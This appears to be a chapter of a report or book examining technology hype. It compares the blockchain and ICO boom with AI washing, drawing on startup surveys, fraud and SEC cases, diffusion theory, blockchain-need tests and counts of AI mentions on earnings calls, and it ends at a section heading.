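*The State of AI 2019*, a report by the British venture capital firm MMC Ventures, is the best-known attempt to count startups that overstate their use of AI. MMC individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 European countries and found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in 1,580 cases, or 56%. It rounded this to 60%, which led to the widely repeated claim that 40% of Europe's AI startups did not use AI. Without rounding, the share lacking evidence of material AI use was 44%.

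This does not mean that 44% of them were lying. Some of the companies had never called themselves AI companies, according to David Kelnar, MMC's head of research (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Websites that catalogue startups had put them in that category, and many did not correct the mistake, which is much less serious than making the claim themselves. The review also relied on the companies' own websites, product documents and other materials, so it could have passed a company that convincingly described a nonexistent AI system and failed one that used AI without publicizing it.

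Startups labelled as AI companies could attract between 15% and 50% more funding than other technology companies, according to a summary of the research by HEC Paris, a business school. MMC Ventures found that since 2015 AI companies had raised larger rounds than other software companies at every stage from seed funding (a startup's first outside money) to Series C (usually its third large round of venture capital). Their valuations were also higher.

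MMC gave two reasons why AI companies raise more money. AI products take longer to build and need expensive specialists, so the companies need more funding. Venture investment in early-stage AI companies had also risen 15-fold in five years while the number of good candidates stayed small, which inflated the amounts. MMC advised investors to ask whether they were willing to "overpay".

The premium therefore reflects both the value of the word and the cost of the technology. Separating them would require knowing whether the 1,250 companies without visible AI also raised more than ordinary software companies. If they did, investors were paying for the label. Otherwise, investors were better at checking than the founders in Winecoff and Watkins's study thought. Without that comparison, 15% to 50% is best read as an upper limit on what the word alone was worth. MMC also had a stake in the sector,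 since half the money it had invested in the previous two years had gone to AI companies. That might have led it to describe the sector generously, but gave it little reason to invent the finding that 44% of the sector's companies didn't belong there.

### How an ICO worked

Blockchain startups could raise money through an initial coin offering, without convincing a venture fund. An offering usually went through the following steps.

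1. The founders published a white paper, a document that described the project, the team, the schedule and the terms of the sale. Most had no working product yet.
2. Buyers registered, and many issuers checked their identities to comply with laws against money laundering.
3. The founders sold newly created tokens, often in several stages over some months, with better terms for those who bought early. Buyers usually paid in another cryptocurrency, and they could not reverse the payment.
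4. The founders tried to get the token listed on one or more online exchanges.
5. Buyers could then sell their tokens to anybody, whether or not the project had produced anything.

Token buyers generally did not receive a share in the company. Founders planned platforms where customers would have to pay with the token, so the token was supposed to gain value as more people used the platform. Many people bought tokens to resell them.

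*Digital Tulips?* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2018) traces initial coin offerings (ICOs) to a project called MasterCoin, which raised about $500,000 in August 2013. Ethereum raised more than $15 million a year later, and in 2015 a standard format for tokens on its blockchain made the process much easier to copy. There were 9 ICOs in 2015, 74 in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2017.

ICOs raised more than $6.2 billion in 2017 and more than $7.8 billion in 2018, according to Feng, Li and two colleagues at the universities of Toronto and British Columbia. They cite an estimate that the average ICO raised 10 to 20 times as much as an ordinary startup at the same stage. A company with a white paper and no product could thus raise as much as a startup usually does after years of results.

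The four researchers then asked how many of these projects needed a blockchain. They drew a random sample of 355 from 1,583 ICOs with available white papers, held between January 2016 and June 2018, and read the white papers. The token was an integral part of the product in only 55 cases. Another 200 projects offered something not directly tied to their blockchain, and the remaining 100 either did not explain what the token could buy or used the sale purely to raise money. About 85% did not need the technology they were advertising. Of these, 59% still raised money, $6.1 million on average.

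Feng and colleagues accepted the claims in the white papers, so they probably missed some fakes. But whether a project "needs" a blockchain is partly a matter of judgement, and a founder could sincerely have thought that it did.

They also found that buyers could partly tell which projects had a real use for a blockchain. After allowing for other differences, those projects raised more money and were more likely to get their tokens listed. Buyers gave a real use more weight after cryptocurrency prices crashed than before. During the boom, even a careless buyer could expect to sell at a profit, so buyers had little reason to read a white paper closely.

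### Returns and survival

Benedetti and Kostovetsky combined ICO listings from five websites with market prices and data from the projects' Twitter accounts. They identified 2,390 ICOs that had finished by the end of April 2018. On average, tokens began trading 16 days after the sale, at an opening price 179% above what buyers had paid. Leaving out tokens that never reached an exchange would make ICOs look better than they were, so they also calculated returns by counting any token not listed within 60 days as a total loss and subtracting the general rise in cryptocurrencies. The average return was still 82%.

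Token prices kept climbing after listing, beating the cryptocurrency market by an average of 48% over the first 30 days of trading and 150% to 430% over 180 days, depending on the benchmark. The wide range suggests that a few tokens with enormous gains and the choice of benchmark account for much of the result, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical buyer earned. Fortune (2018) reported the economists' guess that early buyers did so well because founders had not yet learned how to price their tokens.

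The period matters even more, because the data end in April 2018, a few months into a crash that lasted until December, and almost all the money had come in since January 2017. The returns are therefore those of people who bought during a boom and sold before or soon after it ended. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli, in *ICO investors*, also found positive average returns nine months after the sale, but attributed most of them to the rising price of ether, Ethereum's own currency, so those buyers would have made much of the same gain by holding ether.

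Benedetti and Kostovetsky's survival estimate received more attention. They treated a project as dead if its Twitter account was silent in the fifth month after the ICO, and by this measure only 44.2% of projects survived 120 days. That figure combines three very different groups of projects.

| Outcome of the ICO | Projects | Silent in the fifth month |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no money raised and never listed | 694 | 83% |
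| Raised some money but never listed | 420 | 52% |
| Listed on an exchange | 440 | 16% |

Nearly half of the projects in the table had apparently found no buyers, so it isn't surprising that most of them disappeared. Among the other 860, about a third were silent on Twitter after four months, which is still a bad record for companies that had just raised money. Twitter activity is an imperfect measure, because a team could work without tweeting or keep tweeting after it had stopped working. Even a company that survived for four months may not have produced anything people use.

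Some of the losses came from theft. In July 2017, hackers changed the payment instructions for CoinDash's ICO and took $7 million in half an hour. Some organisers were criminals themselves, and Benedetti and Kostovetsky mention a Vietnamese pyramid scheme that raised $650 million through an ICO and vanished. But they thought a more common fraud was for founders to keep up the appearance of work while they slowly abandoned the project and kept most of the money. This is very hard to distinguish from a startup that tried and failed, as most startups do.

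### What venture investors check

AI startups have raised most of their money by selling shares to professional investors. They took about half of all venture funding worldwide in 2025, far more than ICOs raised in 2017 and 2018 together, and their portion rose further in early 2026. Much of this went to the leading AI developers in a few very large rounds, so AI's share of the funding is larger than its share of startups. But AI companies also make up most of the recent intakes of Y Combinator, the best-known programme for funding and advising new startups. In 2018, by MMC Ventures' count, one in 12 new European startups had put AI at the centre of its business. When most startups in an intake claim to use AI, the claim no longer helps any of them stand out, although omitting it might still count against a company.

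Equity investors can afford to spend more than token buyers on checking a startup's technology. If an expert review costs $20,000, that is 0.4% of a $5 million investment but 40 times a $500 token purchase. Thousands of small buyers could in theory share the cost, but each would prefer that someone else pay.

Venture funds and token buyers also have different reasons to check a startup's claims. A venture fund usually cannot sell its stake for years, so it needs the company to work. A token buyer who could sell after 16 days mainly needed the next buyer to be optimistic. A fund can also negotiate to see the company's accounts before investing, take a seat on the board, and pay in stages so that a company that misses its targets gets no more money. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli note that ICO buyers lacked the protections that early-stage investors traditionally have.

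Funds may not use these rights carefully. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that a few investors have experts who know AI inside out, but that the vast majority do not look closely because they do not understand it. Another said that after a three-minute pitch and two minutes of questions, four out of five investors on a small panel got in touch. These were only expressions of interest, and checks normally come later. But one participant said that when money is plentiful, investors come looking for you. Founders can then choose among them, so an investor who asks awkward questions may lose the deal to a competitor.

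### The case against Nate

The clearest example of an overstated claim getting past investors' checks is so far only an allegation. In about 2018, Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. He told investors that AI did this without human help except in rare "edge cases". American prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* gives their account.

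According to the indictment, Nate's app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines typed in the orders by hand. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the system never became reliable. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

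The prosecutors also allege that he repeated the claim while investors were doing their checks. If so, investors asked the right question and got a false answer. To find out the truth, they would have needed to see the dashboard or watch orders going through. In the software example a trial reveals everything, but a customer who tried Nate's app would have seen the sneakers arrive as promised without learning how the company provided the service. That matters much more to an investor than to a customer, because a service that depends on people in a call centre gets more expensive with every order.

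Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted, but the practice the indictment describes is not unusual. One of Winecoff and Watkins's participants had complained about it three years earlier.

### Enforcement after the ICO boom

American securities law allows enthusiasm but prohibits false statements about things that matter to investors. It also requires anyone selling securities to the public to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Since a 1946 Supreme Court ruling involving a company called Howey, securities have included arrangements in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' work. Most ICOs closely resembled these arrangements.

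Benedetti and Kostovetsky write that officials of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in 2018 that they considered nearly all tokens to be securities, but that the agency was then taking action only against clearly fraudulent schemes. The SEC also set up a website for a made-up "Howey Coin", with a white paper and fake celebrity endorsements, to show people what a bad offering looks like. China and South Korea had banned initial coin offerings (ICOs) in late 2017.

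Later the SEC also pursued companies whose main offence was failing to register their token sales. The messaging company Telegram had raised $1.7 billion for a token, and in 2020 it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion. It could return that much because it was a real company that still had much of the money.

In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove that somebody lied. The founders of Centra, which had raised $32 million through an ICO, invented business deals and listed nonexistent people on their website. Police arrested them in 2018, and they later pleaded guilty. On 24 August 2026, a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, a co-founder of the startup Block Bits, of wire fraud and conspiracy. He had told investors that the company's automatic trading platform was running when it was not, as Law360 reported in *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. His co-founder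 testified against him under a plea agreement. Faridi (2026), in *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*, puts the investors' losses at nearly $1 million.

Long Blockchain, the former iced-tea company, shows how narrow the law can be. In 2021 the SEC revoked the registration of its shares because the company had stopped filing financial reports. The agency also sued three people for insider trading, alleging that they misused advance knowledge of the switch to blockchain. It did not treat the name change as an offence. A company may lawfully change its plans, even to enter a field it knows nothing about, if it describes the change truthfully.

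### AI washing in court

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, was using the term "AI washing" for false claims about AI by December 2023. The law firm O'Melveny, in *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024), describes two March 2024 settlements as the first enforcement actions over such claims.

Both cases concerned investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed. The SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, claims the SEC also found false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

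The SEC relied mainly on the Investment Advisers Act, as Mayer Brown explained in *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024). That law holds advisers to a stricter standard than ordinary companies and includes a specific rule against untrue statements in their advertising. The two cases were therefore relatively easy to bring, and they are a poor guide to how a court would treat a software startup that calls its product "AI-powered".

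Prosecutors have used general fraud laws in startup cases, including Saniger's. In November 2024 they charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose company AllHere made a chatbot for schools, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The central allegation was that she had misstated the company's revenue and customers, an old kind of fraud that also occurs outside AI. Counting every such case as AI washing would exaggerate how often people lie about the technology itself.

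The SEC's suits of autumn 2026 concern alleged frauds that are even further removed from startups overstating real products. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit against two shell entities that allegedly impersonated advisers at well-known financial firms, drew more than 300 people into WhatsApp groups, and took $12.5 million through a nonexistent AI trading platform for cryptocurrency. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives losses of more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes, a total that may include the same victims. If these allegations are true, "AI" and "crypto" were used only to lure investors.

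### What enforcement can't reach

The examples in Winecoff and Watkins's interviews would mostly be safe from prosecution. A figure for top-5 accuracy is true. A startup that a database wrongly lists as an AI company has made no statement. A founder who predicts that AI will transform an industry within three years is giving an opinion, which is hard to prove false unless there is evidence that the founder did not believe it.

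Enforcement is also slow and rare. Delphia made its false claims over four years, and the indictment came seven years after Nate was founded. In the software example, a weak vendor gained $40,000 by exaggerating. If the authorities caught one such vendor in 100, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make exaggeration unprofitable on average. The threat of prison changes that calculation for founders who lie outright. Founders who merely choose the most flattering number have more to fear from a customer or investor who asks what it measures.

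The SEC is paying more attention to listed companies' claims. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors and that inaccurate statements could lead to action, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* lists the two kinds of fraud he is looking for: schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI.

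This enforcement does not rest on a special rule on AI. In June 2024 the SEC's staff explained that existing disclosure requirements could cover AI, and that companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about its prospects. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which had found companies' disclosures uneven, recommended that they define what they mean by "AI" and explain how their boards oversee it. Neither document is binding. Having companies define the term would probably do more against loose claims than another fine of Delphia's size, because investors could check a company's use of AI against its definition. Without a definition, "AI" covers almost any software that learned from data.

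## How a technology comes to be offered for every industry

Many of the people who recommended blockchain for diamonds, medical records and elections seem to have believed what they said, so fraud explains little of why they recommended it. Their reasoning went roughly as follows, and each step sounded plausible.

1. Someone has a working case. Bitcoin lets strangers pay each other without a bank.
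2. Someone describes the case in general terms. Bitcoin is a ledger without a trusted keeper or, more loosely, a way for several parties to share a record.
3. Others look for industries that fit the description. Almost every industry has records that several parties share, so the list grows quickly.
4. Consultants and research firms estimate what the technology could be worth in each industry and add up the estimates.
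5. Vendors build or relabel a product for each industry.
6. Conferences and the press report the list, the forecasts and the products as news, and their audiences go looking for more industries.

The reasoning usually goes wrong at the second step, which describes Bitcoin as "a way for several parties to share a record." That description leaves out the particular conditions under which Bitcoin works, so it doesn't show that the technology would suit every industry where several parties share records.

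People who repeat a forecast rarely check what it is based on. In 2017 Gartner forecast that blockchain would add more than $3.1 trillion in business value by 2030. In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, by adding up the value of 63 separate uses. Such a total depends on the estimate for each use, and readers who see only the total can't tell which estimates are doubtful.

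### The story a community tells

Swanson and Ramiller (1997), in *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation*, explained the spread of business software by an "organizing vision", the story that vendors, consultants, journalists, academics and users together tell about what a technology is for. The story helps managers interpret an unfamiliar technology and makes adopting it look legitimate, so that they can defend the decision to their boards. It also mobilises a market, because suppliers and trainers can organise around a widely known product.

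Earlier researchers thought that the first organisations to adopt a technology choose it on its merits for them, and that only later ones adopt it because it has become normal. Swanson and Ramiller argued that the shared story about a technology matters from the start. If that story is still vague after the first organisations have adopted the technology, later adoption is likely to slow.

Around 2000, "application service providers" rented out software that customers used over a network. According to *20 Years Old but Still a Teenager?*, Kim and Miranda's (2018) review of research on the theory, Wendy Currie found that the incoherent story about these services held back adoption and eventually contributed to their demise. Companies now rent much of their software this way, as "software as a service" or "the cloud". The idea was evidently sound, although faster internet connections may have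 helped it as much as a better story did.

The buzzword gives people a short name for the story. Swanson suspects, in *Talking the IS Innovation Walk*, that many managers first encounter a technology by hearing its buzzword. They can recognize the term ERP without knowing that it stands for enterprise resource planning, which is software that runs a company's orders, stock and accounts in one system. The term came from a 1990 Gartner report that presented ERP as the next generation of planning software for manufacturers. By the late 1990s, companies outside manufacturing were buying it too.

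Managers can consider a technology important without understanding it. Swanson describes a 1996 survey by Ramiller that asked executives about three technologies. They rated electronic commerce the most important, although its story was still immature. They rated CASE, a set of tools for automating programming, the least important, although they found it the easiest to understand. They were right about electronic commerce, so a vague story does not prove that a technology is useless.

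Swanson, Ramiller and Wang (2025), in *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world*, reviewed more than 150 publications on the theory, covering some 46 technologies, but concluded that its influence had largely stayed within information systems. In their smaller review, Kim and Miranda found no study whose main purpose was to test an existing theory. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because a technology that works gives people a clearer story to tell. The theory describes well how a technology gains an audience, but there is less evidence that it can predict which technologies will last.

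### Who gains from a longer list

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) puts more weight on the people who promote new techniques. It defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief, spread by "fashion setters", that a technique is at the forefront of rational management progress. These fashion setters are consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press. Managers have to look rational and up to date to shareholders, employees and customers, often when nobody knows which method works best, so they need a steady supply of techniques that look both effective and new.

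Abrahamson described four stages in the supply of management techniques. First, managers or fashion setters create a technique or revive a forgotten one. Fashion setters then select the techniques they expect to be in demand. Next, they process each technique by working out an argument to persuade managers that their companies are falling behind in some way and that the technique is the most efficient remedy. As proof, they may cite a scientific study or merely the fact that a successful company uses the technique. Finally, they spread the argument through books, magazines and journals.

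Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. Promoters credited quality circles with Japan's industrial success and urged American firms of every kind to copy them. He cites an estimate that 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted them in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about them peaked in 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986.

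Abrahamson thought managers had reasons beyond gullibility for adopting fashionable techniques. Their companies face real economic problems, and trying a technique can teach them something, although they may also have other reasons for following the crowd. But he argued that fashion setters, such as business schools and consulting firms, compete to be early. One that is late to a technique looks out of date and loses support, so waiting for good evidence puts it at a disadvantage.

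The people along the chain gain and lose quite different things.

| Who | Gain from adding another industry | Loss if the technology doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and early investors | a larger market to describe, and so a higher price for their shares or tokens | the value of whatever they have not yet sold |
| Consultants and research firms | fees, and a name for spotting trends early | some reputation, if anyone checks old forecasts |
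| Vendors | new customers | the cost of failed trials, which customers often share |
| Conferences and the press | speakers, tickets and readers | very little |
| Companies that buy | possibly a better system, and a modern image | the budget and the staff time |

The conference organiser NEXT looks back on its own coverage of blockchain in *We were wrong about blockchain. We're making the same mistake with AI*, published in March 2026. In 2016 a speaker told its audience that blockchain would let people dismantle the big internet platforms and rebuild them with shared ownership. In 2017 another called it a "protocol of trust" that would replace "data monarchy" with "data democracy". NEXT kept publishing articles on the subject until late 2022, then stopped without explanation. It had not decided that blockchain had failed, or even noticed that it had stopped writing about it. NEXT considers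 AI a more substantial technology with more genuine adoption, but finds the way people promote it familiar.

### Four industries on the blockchain list

Three conditions justify the drawbacks of Bitcoin's design. The coins exist only on the ledger, so the ledger cannot be wrong about where they are. Anyone may join, so the participants are strangers, and they have chosen not to rely on a keeper such as a bank. Supply chains, health records, voting and land titles were early candidates for blockchain, but they differ from Bitcoin in most of these respects.

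| Use | Does the thing itself exist on the ledger? | Are the people who write to it strangers? | Is there already a keeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin payments | yes | yes | no |
| Supply chains | no, the goods are in trucks and warehouses | no, they are firms with contracts | often a large buyer or a software company |
| Health records | no, the record describes a patient | no, they are hospitals, laboratories and doctors | usually a hospital or health service |
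| Voting | the vote could, but the voter's identity could not | no, voters have to register | yes, the election authority, which some voters may distrust |
| Land titles | no, and courts decide who owns the land | no, they are officials and notaries | yes, the land registry |

Voting comes closest to a real need, because the parties distrust one another and the public wants to check the result. But votes must also be secret, or someone could bribe or threaten voters. Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, knew of no proposed system that anyone had shown to be secure, verifiable and private at once. As for land, Pichel (2017), in *Prerequisites for Incorporating Blockchain into a Registry*, reported that Bitfury, ChromaWay and a growing number of other firms were approaching property registries around the world, but he thought it too early for advocates to declare victory. If a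 court finds that a registry has recorded the wrong owner, somebody needs the authority to change the register.

### A test of need for supply chains

Wüst and Gervais, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, published a flow chart for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain. Users answer up to six questions.

1. Do you need to store data? If not, you need no database of any kind.
2. Does more than one party write to it? If not, an ordinary database is faster.
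3. Is there a trusted third party that is always online? If so, it can keep the record.
4. Are all the writers known? If not, a permissionless blockchain like Bitcoin's may fit.
5. Do all the writers trust one another? If so, they can share an ordinary database.
6. Does the public need to check the record? The answer decides only whether a permissioned blockchain should be open for anyone to read.

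A supply chain passes the first two questions, since many companies have to record where goods are, but it probably fails the third. Skuchain, a company that sold blockchain software for supply chains, acknowledged to Wüst and Gervais that a single source of truth would be enough for most features. A database run by Skuchain would provide one.

Suppose the companies reject any central keeper. They still know one another, which rules out a permissionless blockchain, so the choice depends on the fifth question, whether they trust one another. If they do, they can share a database. If they don't, the chart leads to a permissioned blockchain, but then they can't rely on the data either. Someone has to record that a crate arrived and that the fruit was fresh, and a dishonest warehouse can enter false information. Wüst and Gervais concluded that a blockchain adds little either way, unless some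 technical means can securely connect the physical goods to the digital record.

Some goods are easier to track on a blockchain than others. Everledger had registered more than a million diamonds on its blockchain. A cut diamond normally stays the same, so a buyer can compare the stone with its entry. Wheat is often mixed with other farmers' wheat before it becomes flour and then bread. A set of test questions from the World Economic Forum, which OpenGov Asia reported, uses wheat as its example of an asset that is difficult to track on a blockchain because it changes form.

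Supporters reasonably reply that even if a warehouse operator can lie, a blockchain permanently records who said what and when, so the operator can't quietly change its story after customers fall ill. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't require a blockchain. Gerard (2018), a critic of the whole field, points out in *Do you need a Blockchain?* that programmers had been using such records for decades. Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 to manage the Linux source code, links each version to earlier ones by hashes, and anyone can copy the full history. If every company in a supply chain keeps a copy of such a log, tampering will show.

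Gerard also thinks the flow chart recommends blockchains too readily. He quotes a Reddit user who applied it to storing the Linux source code. There is data to store, there are many writers, coders should not have to stay connected to a central server, and anyone may propose a change. Given those answers, the chart recommends a permissionless blockchain for a job that Git already does well. Wüst and Gervais could reply that only Torvalds and his deputies count as writers, because only they write to the official copy, and that would change the chart's answer.

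The chart does lead to a blockchain in some cases. Wüst and Gervais found a good one in payments between banks. The banks' identities are known, but they don't fully trust one another, and the central bank may not want to approve every transfer itself. The central bank can also issue the money directly on the ledger.

### A second test for health records

The guide by Yaga and colleagues reprints a decision chart from the US Department of Homeland Security. A project "may" have a useful case for a blockchain only if the answer to every question on the chart is yes.

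- Do you need a shared, consistent store of data?
- Does more than one organisation contribute to it?
- Will records stay as they are, with no later changes or deletions?
- Will you keep sensitive identifying information out of it?
- Do the contributors find it hard to agree on who should control it?
- Do you want a tamperproof log of everything they write?

Hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories all add to a patient's history, and patients often complain that their records are not transferred when they go from one place to another. So the first two answers are yes, and the last could be too. But doctors correct diagnoses, and privacy law may require a hospital to delete data. Yaga and colleagues explain that a blockchain can mark an old entry as deleted, but the data stays in the chain.

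The fourth question raises a more serious problem for health records. *Before the blockchain* (Route Fifty, 2018) reports a talk in which Anil John, who managed the department's work on the technology, advised against putting any personal or medical information on a blockchain because someone may eventually break the encryption. A hospital that learns its encryption is weak can re-encrypt its own database, but it cannot recall copies that other organisations hold, and the information may stay sensitive for the patient's whole life.

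A common way around this is to leave the records in ordinary databases and put only their hashes on the blockchain. The hashes show whether anyone has altered a record, but a doctor who needs the record still has to get it from the hospital that holds it, in a format the doctor's software can read. Gerard writes that "Your actual problem is usually cleaning up your data and its formats", and hashes don't help with that.

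John estimated in 2018 that 80% to 90% of the uses people were proposing for blockchain did not need one. Feng and colleagues found almost the same share, about 85%, among ICOs. Neither figure is precise, but they came from different evidence: John was an official looking at government projects, while Feng and colleagues were academics reading startups' white papers. Yaga and colleagues described the typical company as starting from "we want to use blockchain somewhere" and then looking for a place to put it. By April 2026, the standards agency's list of uses was much shorter. Its workshop paper (NIST, 2026) gave tracing goods, protecting records and auditing transactions as examples of what organisations had adopted or piloted private blockchains for. It is unclear how many of these went beyond a trial.

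### Why AI has a better claim to be general

For AI, this process started with ChatGPT, which could write a decent letter. People generalized from this that computers could now work with language, and since nearly every office job involves language, the list of industries was again almost endless. This time, the new uses shared the feature that made the original one work. Letters, contracts and customer complaints are all text, which the model takes in and produces, so the same model can attempt all three without being rebuilt.

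Economists call technologies such as steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual criteria in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995).

- It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it.
- It keeps improving over time.
- Improvements in it make invention more worthwhile in the industries that use it, and their inventions in turn make it more valuable. The electric motor, for example, allowed factory owners to redesign their buildings, because machines no longer had to stand along a central drive shaft.

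Language models fit all three criteria better than blockchain does. People in most office jobs have some use for them, the models of 2026 can do work that those of 2022 could not, and a hospital or law firm can build its own tools on top of them. Blockchains also improved, and smart contracts prompted further inventions, but mostly in trading and lending tokens. The criteria are still much easier to apply in hindsight, because in a technology's early years people have to guess how many industries will end up using it.

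Researchers have tried to improve on guessing by looking at individual job tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a US government database of the tasks done in each occupation. Its title plays on the name of OpenAI's models and economists' abbreviation for general-purpose technologies. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. People and GPT-4, a language model, judged each task from its description.

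By one estimate, about 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed when software that developers could build around the model was included. By the same estimate, about 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

These figures are good evidence that the technology will have uses in many industries, but weak evidence that any particular product is worth buying. The judges read descriptions of tasks and did not time anyone doing them. More than two-thirds of the exposure also depended on additional software, much of which did not yet exist. A buyer still has to find out whether that software works and fits the company's data and rules.

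A task can count as exposed to AI and still make a poor product. Suppose an employee takes 30 minutes to write a letter, but only 15 minutes with an AI draft, including checking, so the task counts as exposed. If one letter in 50 now goes out with a serious mistake that takes ten hours to fix, mistakes add an average of 12 minutes per letter, and the real saving is 3 minutes. If the mistake takes 15 hours to fix, the company loses 3 minutes per letter. An exposure study would give the task the same score in both cases.

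Code is easier to check because programmers can run tests that catch many mistakes with little effort. Claims about AI in software development are therefore easier to believe than the same claims about, say, legal advice, where an error may not show until a case reaches court. NEXT makes a similar distinction between work that someone can check against an objective standard and decisions for which a person has to be accountable. It predicts that humans will keep making those decisions, but this depends on institutions, and companies could choose otherwise. A vendor that sells both kinds of work as "AI" is relying on the success of the first to sell the second.

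### Counting the word in earnings calls

Managers of listed companies discuss their quarterly results with investors on conference calls known as earnings calls. The data firm FactSet counts how many call transcripts from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, contain the term "AI".

| Results for | Mentions of "AI" |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 210 companies |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 241 companies |
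| First quarter of 2025 | 210 companies |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 292 calls |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 306 calls |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | more than 65% of calls |
| First quarter of 2026 | 337 calls |

The 2024 figures come from FactSet analyst Butters (2024) and from Butters (2025), *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Earnings Calls*. For 2025, the first- and fourth-quarter figures come from FactSet, and the second- and third-quarter figures come from Estrada (2025), *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*. The latest count is from Butters (2026), *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*. FactSet switched from counting companies to counting calls in the middle of 2025. A company normally holds one such call a quarter, so the two counts should be close, but some of the jump from 210 to 292 may come from the change of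 method.

FactSet's published averages also give an idea of these counts in earlier years. In the second quarter of 2024, the five-year average was 88 companies and the ten-year average was 55, so the earlier five years must have averaged about 22 companies a quarter (twice 55, minus 88). That period, from mid-2014 to mid-2019, includes the whole first blockchain boom and a machine learning boom. The 2026 count is about 15 times that average.

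The closest count for blockchain comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found 224 American companies that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency in 8-K forms between 2009 and mid-2018. More companies than that mentioned AI in one quarter of 2026, even though the AI count covers only the 500 largest companies and the blockchain count covers the whole stock market over more than nine years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because companies file 8-Ks only for important events, while FactSet counts even a single passing remark on a call.

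Mentioning AI on an earnings call does not show that a company uses it. A manager who brings it up may be describing a product, answering an analyst's question or explaining why customers are leaving. Investors do not seem to have rewarded companies just for mentioning AI. From the end of 2025 to 10 March 2026, shares of companies that mentioned it on their fourth-quarter calls rose by 1.5% on average, compared with 5.6% for the others. Technology and financial firms mention AI most, so the gap may reflect a bad few months for those industries.

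### How labels stretch and get replaced

When a label becomes too common to set a product apart, vendors have a reason to look for another. In 2025 many of them chose "AI agent", which implies that the software acts with some autonomy. A program that drafts a reply for an employee to send is an assistant, but a vendor may be tempted to call it an agent after adding a button that sends the reply automatically. Gartner used the term "agent washing" for relabelling existing chatbots, assistants and office automation software as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling "agentic AI" offered genuine agents.

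A new name can also distance a technology from disappointments associated with its old one. An information systems manager whom Ramiller interviewed called the "data warehouse" of the 1990s a 30-year-old concept under a different name. Blockchain's promoters turned to "Web3", a name for a future internet that users would own. By August 2022, NEXT was writing that Web3 might turn out to have nothing to do with blockchains.

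Governments can change labels too. In late September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename a Company*, 2026). He had called "artificial" a terrible word. According to the order, the technology can do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence, but in unscripted remarks Trump presented the change as branding. The White House said that AI executives had agreed to use the new term. On 4 October Elon Musk wrote that he would change the name of his company SpaceXAI, which had been called xAI until earlier that year, to SpaceXSI, though no filing had confirmed this by then.

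The older meanings of the two terms are very different. "Artificial intelligence" dates from a research meeting in 1956 and covers working software, even a simple spam filter. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for a hypothetical machine far more capable than humans. If companies adopt the official usage, a bank could truthfully say that it has used super intelligence against card fraud since 2010. FactSet's count of "AI" would also fall as managers switched to "SI", even if their companies were using the same software.

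## Why companies adopt what others are adopting

A manager may doubt what vendors and consultants say about a technology and still buy it because competitors have. This can be sensible, since the competitors may know something the manager doesn't, shareholders may think less of a company that holds back, and catching up later may be expensive. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but bad results can stop the copying more easily with some of them than with others.

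### How two companies can start a bandwagon

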